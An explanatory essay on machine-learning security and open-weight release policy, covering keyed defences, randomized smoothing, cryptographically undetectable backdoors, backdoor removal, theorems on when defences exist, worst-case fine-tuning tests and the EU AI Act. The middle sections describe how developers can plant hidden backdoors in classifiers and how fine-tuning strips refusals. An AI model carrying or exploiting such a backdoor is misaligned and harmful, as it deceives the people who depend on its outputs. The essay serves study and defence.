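The attacker searched for the key by starting from a random one, swapping two of its entries, and keeping the swap if the model classified a batch of 128 pictures more accurately. This worked against the second version because a partly correct key gives partly correct answers, so the attacker can tell when a guess is closer to the real key. With a good cipher such as AES, decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in a single bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does.

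The second version therefore fails the requirement that a secret be impossible to extract, at least once the weights are public. This search failed against the third version, but that version has no more possible keys than the second. Its key is equivalent to about 45 bits, shorter than MIFARE Classic's 48-bit key, which was itself too short, although testing each guess requires running the model.

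There is a bigger gap in the evidence about attackers who query the system. AprilPyone and Kiya suggest that a provider could store the key and apply it to every picture it receives, but their black-box attackers could query the model only with a wrong key. In such a service, the provider would apply the right key to the attacker's pictures too, so the attacker could measure how small changes affect the answers without learning the key. Taran and colleagues left attacks that do not use gradients to future work.

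Replacing the key also requires the defender to retrain the classifier. That is affordable for a small image classifier, but re-keying a language model trained from scratch to expect scrambled text would cost as much as building it did.

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) uses a key to detect attacks. Shumailov and colleagues trained a network to keep some of its internal values within chosen limits on ordinary inputs, and raised an alarm whenever an input pushed a value outside them. The choice of values and limits is the key, so a manufacturer could give its industrial customers a different key from the one in its mass-market product. On handwritten digits, the alarm caught 99% of crude one-step attacks but only 14% of successful attacks by a stronger method that takes several steps. Shumailov and colleagues accept that such methods can break the defence. They wanted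 small devices to be able to reject low-effort attacks with almost no extra computation.

All these figures come from the designers' own tests, which have a poor record in this field. AprilPyone and Kiya tried several attacks adapted to their defence, including one that combined gradients from 30 different keys, and none succeeded more than 7% of the time against the first and third versions. But none of the three papers connects the attacker's task to a problem that mathematicians have reason to think is hard. Without such a connection, a large number of possible keys means only that trying them all would be slow.

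### Fresh randomness and certified answers

A system can also draw new random numbers for every input and discard them afterwards. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a proper secret, but it does not guarantee a good defence. An attacker who knows how the system draws its numbers can look for an input that works on most draws. An input that works on 60% of draws gives the attacker a 60% chance of success, whereas guessing a 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of 2^−128.

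Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned random noise into a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning answer, and p is more than half, then no change to the picture smaller than

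R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a share p of a bell curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to each value. The formula holds because moving the centre of the noise a short distance moves only a limited part of it across any boundary between answers.

This guarantee requires no long-term secret and no assumption about the attacker's computing power. The operator can publish the weights, the method and σ. But the guarantee covers only small changes. If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is 99%, then R is 0.58. A change of 8/255, the usual limit in attack experiments, to all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 picture has a size of 1.74. To cover that at the same p, σ would have to be 0.75, and few pictures would be recognisable under so much noise.

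It also takes a lot of computation. The operator has to estimate p from a sample, and if 1,000 copies all get the same answer, that shows only that p is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. Even 100,000 unanimous copies raise R to just 0.95. A more basic problem for language models is that a jailbreak can rewrite the request completely, and this formula covers only small changes.

### Keys that belong to the attacker

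Cryptographers have given learned models a real key, but it belongs to whoever trained the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

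The first method works on any classifier. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the decision if the signature is valid. The bank can test the model as often as it likes without finding an application that triggers the backdoor, because only the company can produce valid signatures. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

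Someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component but still could not trigger it. Fine-tuning might not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network, at about the same size, so that it gives the same answers but its weight gradients are all zero, which means ordinary training steps leave it unchanged.

The second method hides the backdoor even from anyone with the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. A dishonest developer follows the training procedure exactly but draws these weights from a subtly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require efficiently solving certain lattice problems, like those behind the new post-quantum cryptography standards. A variant relies instead on the difficulty of finding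 a faint pattern planted in random data.

This second kind of key is a poor secret. The developer triggers the backdoor by adding the key k to an input x, so anyone who sees both versions can compute

k = (x + k) − x.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version the key gives its owner no advantage, because people without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

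Their own backdoor works in networks of any depth and does give its owner an advantage. The developer can change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, which could help a forbidden picture pass as a harmless one. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, assuming lattice problems are hard. The versions of the model with and without the backdoor are also so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

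The theorem applies only if the first layer has random weights that the developer never trains and turns a long input into a much shorter list of numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Language model developers normally train every layer, so neither this proof nor the earlier ones for hidden backdoors cover their models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other teams that recently built backdoors for more ordinary image classifiers, with weaker guarantees that nobody can detect them.

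These results also affect audits of training. An auditor who replays a published training run, as Donaghy and colleagues propose, would find nothing wrong if the developer had hidden a backdoor in the random starting weights. The auditor also has to know that the developer did not choose the random numbers, and one solution is for the auditor to supply them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

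*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. A dishonest developer can make the model wrong about an input and everything near it, and randomized smoothing would then certify the wrong answer as stable. The paper's method therefore queries the model at random points outside that region.

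Suppose the correct answer h is a linear function of the input, and the user wants it for an input x*, where the model may be wrong. The user picks two random points x and x′ on a straight line through x*, at distances a and b in the same direction. If the model is right about both, the answer at x* follows from

h(x*) = (b · h(x) − a · h(x′)) / (b − a).

The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The developer may have corrupted the model at x*, but corrupting it at the majority of random points would have made it noticeably inaccurate. The hard part of the proof is choosing the pairs so that each point, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input.

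The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on both open and closed models. It assumes nothing about how the developer planted the backdoor and does not rely on any computational problem being hard to solve. However, the user must know a lot about the task. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a rule from another simple class that includes shallow decision trees, and the inputs must follow a known distribution.

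The method also magnifies the model's errors. For an input of n numbers, the basic version for linear functions guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 3,072 numbers, the model must be 61,440 times as accurate as the final answer. A second version magnifies errors less if errors in the true data are harmless. Nobody knows a simple formula of this kind for recognising a face or answering a question, so the method cannot yet clean the models people worry about most.

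### When a defence must exist

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked whether some tasks are impossible to defend. They proved that every classification task that a computer can learn allows at least one of three things:

- a defence, meaning a model that either answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or detects that something is wrong with them
- a transferable attack, meaning inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power
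- a watermark, meaning ordinary-looking questions that someone who copied the model will get wrong, although someone who trained their own could answer them.

The proof treats attackers and defenders as players in a game whose moves are all the programs of a limited size, and it does not assume that any computational problem is hard. It does not show which of the three a particular task allows. The paper also proves that a defence against all attackers exists when the possible rules for labelling inputs are simple enough, as measured by VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity.

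The proof that transferable attacks exist uses a task in which half of the inputs are encrypted. The attacker encrypts a point close to the boundary between two classes, where defenders are most likely to make mistakes. The encryption hides how close the point is to the boundary, so the defender cannot tell that the input is unusual. This example relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data.

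Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, later showed that the watermark is unnecessary. Every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, if the winning side has roughly the square of its opponent's computing power. Their example of an attack needs only ordinary public-key encryption. The defender in their proof publishes the model and the detection method but keeps private the coin toss that determines how an input is checked.

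In practice the guarantee is very weak. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10^24 operations. The square root of that is 2.4 × 10^12 operations, which a single modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. A defender who used as much computation as Apertus's training did would therefore be sure of protection only against attackers with extremely little computing power. The protection itself may also be weak. One choice of settings guarantees only that either the model gets no more than 25% of the attacker's inputs wrong, or the detector flags them at a rate that differs from the normal rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

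These theorems concern tasks with one right answer. Gluch and colleagues also constructed a task with many valid answers that allows neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the advantage in computing power is somewhat smaller. On this task, a defender who does extra work after seeing the input can withstand attackers who would defeat any fixed model of limited size. The proof uses many cryptographic tools, and the extra work is a separate calculation, which is different from a language model reasoning for longer.

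### Hard problems after the discoveries of 2026

Several of these results would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve the problems they rely on.

| Result | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor in any classifier | Reversing some easily computed function |
| Hidden backdoor in a network with one hidden layer | Lattice problems, or finding a planted pattern in random data |
| Backdoor in deep networks with a random first layer | Lattice problems, for the owner's advantage only |
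| Examples of transferable attacks | Breaking homomorphic encryption, or public-key encryption in the later version |
| Smoothing, backdoor removal, and the theorems on which tasks allow a defence | Nothing |

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. None of the results in the table assumes this. They assume only that no method solves the relevant problem in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes 2^√n steps, for example, is faster than exponential but much slower than polynomial. The refutation therefore doesn't invalidate these theorems, though it shows that experts can be wrong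 about which problems are hard.

The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December do not affect the post-quantum standards, so they give no reason to doubt that the lattice problems are hard. They may undermine some older forms of public-key encryption, but the theorem about transferable attacks can use a lattice-based form instead. The signature backdoor needs only one function that is hard to reverse, and cryptographers have many candidates. Anthropic's November attack on lattice problems is more relevant. It would overturn the theorems only if it led to an efficient way to solve the specific problems they use, and even then only for people with a large quantum computer.

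If lattice problems turned out to be easy, inspectors could detect the lattice-based backdoors in networks with one hidden layer. The backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues designed would stay hidden, but their owners might lose their advantage over everyone else.

### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

Two people who exchange encrypted messages trust each other and share a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but a model's users are often the attackers. If a chatbot's operator applied a secret key to every prompt, it would apply the key to jailbreaks too. If a released model needed a key to work, the developer would have to give the key to everyone who downloaded the weights, including people who want to remove the model's refusals. A key could at most protect one company's copy against outsiders, such as someone who plants commands on a web page for a shop's AI agent to read. PGP-Guard,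 the defence that secretly rescales a model's internal units before fine-tuning, has this more limited aim.

A model's lack of a secret key matters less than the lack of an argument that finding a harmful input is hard. The hash functions that people use to check downloaded files have no key, but people can rely on them because nobody knows a practical way to forge a file that matches a given hash. A model with published weights could be secure in the same way if finding a harmful input were as hard.

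Bogdanov and colleagues proved something like this for their restricted networks. Even if the developer is honest, pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs exist, but nobody can find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. This result covers only one unusual kind of attack. Researchers have no comparable argument for the small changes that fool image classifiers or the prompts that jailbreak language models, and attackers keep finding inputs that work.

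## Deciding which parts to release

No key or proof makes a model as safe to publish as a good cipher, so developers have to judge who would gain what from each release. They can publish the weights, data and pipeline separately, or show them privately to a few people. The table compares four options, assuming today's tools.

| Option | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | What users gain |
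|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Gradients, private testing and the ability to remove safeguards | The ability to study the model's internals | A copy they can adapt and nobody can withdraw |
| Publish the weights and data | All of the above, plus sources worth poisoning and languages with little safety training | All of the above, plus the ability to search for a known trigger | All of the above, plus a way to check whether test questions were in the training data |
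| Publish everything | All of the above, plus the design of filters and safeguards | All of the above, plus the ability to review the training code | All of the above, plus a starting point for training their own models |
| Show everything to auditors only | Very little, unless an auditor leaks it | Scrutiny by a few chosen people | An approval they have to take on trust |

Attackers get most of the extra help from the weights. Once the weights are public, keeping the data closed mainly protects the people described in it and the developer's legal position. Zingg and colleagues therefore advise judging each component separately. One compromise they mention is to publish the weights and pipeline but not the data, as the Spanish developers of ALIA did. They also call for research to measure how much risk each component and combination adds.

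### Three kinds of user

Zingg and colleagues work through three imaginary cases. In one, users want to run and customise the model themselves, so the developer has to publish at least the weights. Publishing the data and pipeline as well would do little to help these users verify the model, and could invite lawsuits and attacks, so Zingg and colleagues suggest releasing only the weights. They expect these users to add their own safeguards if told to. But criminals can download the same weights, so releasing them is suitable only if it would be acceptable for criminals to have the model.

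Zingg and colleagues favour closed models for people with little technical expertise, who would neither host nor adapt a model. These users gain little from openness, and an open model may leave them more exposed to attacks, even if a company hosts it with extra protection. They could still benefit indirectly, because any company can host an open model and competition between hosts usually lowers the price.

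In the last case, a state requires a government auditor to approve every model. A fully open release would let the auditor examine everything, but the developer could instead show the components only to the auditor. The developer could also allow unannounced checks that it is still serving the approved model. With either approach, the auditor cannot yet confirm that the data and code produced the weights, and so may inspect material the developer never used. People could then trust an official approval more than they should.

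### Access for selected people

A developer can make a private audit more reliable by publishing a hash of its dataset before training. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but it prevents the developer from showing the auditor a different dataset later. Zingg and colleagues suggest then using public random numbers to select the training documents and their order. If a tenth of the documents are selected, a dishonest developer who needs to train on 250 poisoned documents would have to plant about 2,500. The auditor would still need proof that the developer used the selected documents.

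Researchers often need to experiment on a model as well as inspect it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several tiers of access. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a defined risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled environment in which they run experiments without receiving the weights. A model too dangerous for any tier would not be released.

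Letting verified users download a model's weights is much riskier than giving them access through a sandbox. The operator of a sandbox can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but once a copy of the weights leaks, access can no longer be restricted. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later.

Developers might also split the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe schemes in which users run some layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and nobody knows how much of a large language model would have to stay hidden. The two parts must also communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Developers could instead release an encrypted model that works only on inputs they have encrypted, but current methods handle only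 models with tens of millions of weights.

### Arguments over open release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. But they expected later models to help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thought openness would then help attackers more than defenders.

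They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing models in stages or giving researchers and auditors controlled access. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, but they can delay publishing until society is better prepared.

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published in October 2023, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It accepted that people can abuse open models, but said they can abuse proprietary technology too. It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Research on open models has helped the developers of closed ones, but scrutiny makes a product safer only if someone can fix the flaws people find.

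*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. If a person can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The paper concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. People disagreed about the risk partly because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

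Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, how often public scrutiny leads to a lasting fix, and whether controlled access lets outsiders do the same research that open weights allow.

Other disagreements are about values, including what to do while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want better evidence about the risks, while Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe before opening it, and warn that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences. People who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about how much misuse to accept to keep a few companies from controlling AI, and about who should decide. Seger and colleagues want governments to be able to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing and fines, which would give them the kind of power over developers that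 supporters of openness often distrust.

### Added risk and total risk

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in six steps:

1. Specify who the attacker is and what they want to do.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
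5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answer to the fourth step depends on what the model is compared with. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A new open model is therefore seldom more capable in general than the closed models people can already use.

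A release may add nothing to what people can already do with other open models. When Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, the open model K3.1 Pro had already been available for 27 days and had a higher general score, 337 to Ergo's 323. A general score can hide differences in particular skills, however, and Moonshot had deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to hack.

The total risk can keep growing even when each release adds little. Let C(t) be the ability of the best closed model at time t, and suppose the best open model always trails it by a fixed time L. The ability of the best open model is then

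O(t) = C(t − L).

If L stays at three months, open models improve as fast as closed ones. What an attacker can do without filters or monitoring grows at the same rate, even though each new open model looks unremarkable beside the closed models of the day.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has observed this pattern in hacking. In July 2026 it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same as open models became more capable. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks). Neither model completed the hardest range.

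A developer can truthfully say that its release adds little danger because a rival has already published a similar model, and the rival may have said the same about an earlier one. If developers judge each release only by the danger it adds, many small additions can produce a large danger for which no single developer is held accountable. A limit on the total danger would prevent this.

Comparing open models with closed ones can also make the added risk of release look too small. A closed model's customers may not be able to use its dangerous abilities, because they have to get past filters and account checks. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when such abilities will become available without those protections.

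### Testing the worst version of a model

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of capability in both areas.

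OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to the High level, a limit on total danger. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that they could not, even with the company's own advanced training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, a test of added risk. On most of the evaluations, another open model already scored about as well.

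Such a test gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. OpenAI's staff probably had better methods than most attackers in 2025, but attackers can keep trying for years with newer tools. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI compared its model with a changing baseline, used its own framework and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

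Developers and governments have since paid more attention to hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. According to TechInformed, K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights after this assessment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

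Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how the company compared two versions on tasks that required working attacks on recently disclosed flaws. The version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model is still very capable. Moonshot defended the release partly with an added-risk argument, that K3.1 Pro was less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. These figures describe the model as released, and a worst-case test would also measure how much it would cost an attacker to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning.

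### What EU law relaxes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some open models from part of its rules. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. A research-only licence does not qualify. Developers who qualify do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there.

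The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act therefore requires even closed developers to disclose something about their data, but it does not require anyone to publish the full dataset.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although developers can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate other models. Training the larger of the first Apertus models took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are open. An open licence also does not exempt applications built on a model if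 the Act bans them or classes them as high-risk.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the models. Zingg and colleagues worry that lighter duties could leave open models with less scrutiny. The Act does not require developers to run a worst-case test before publishing the weights of models below the systemic-risk threshold.
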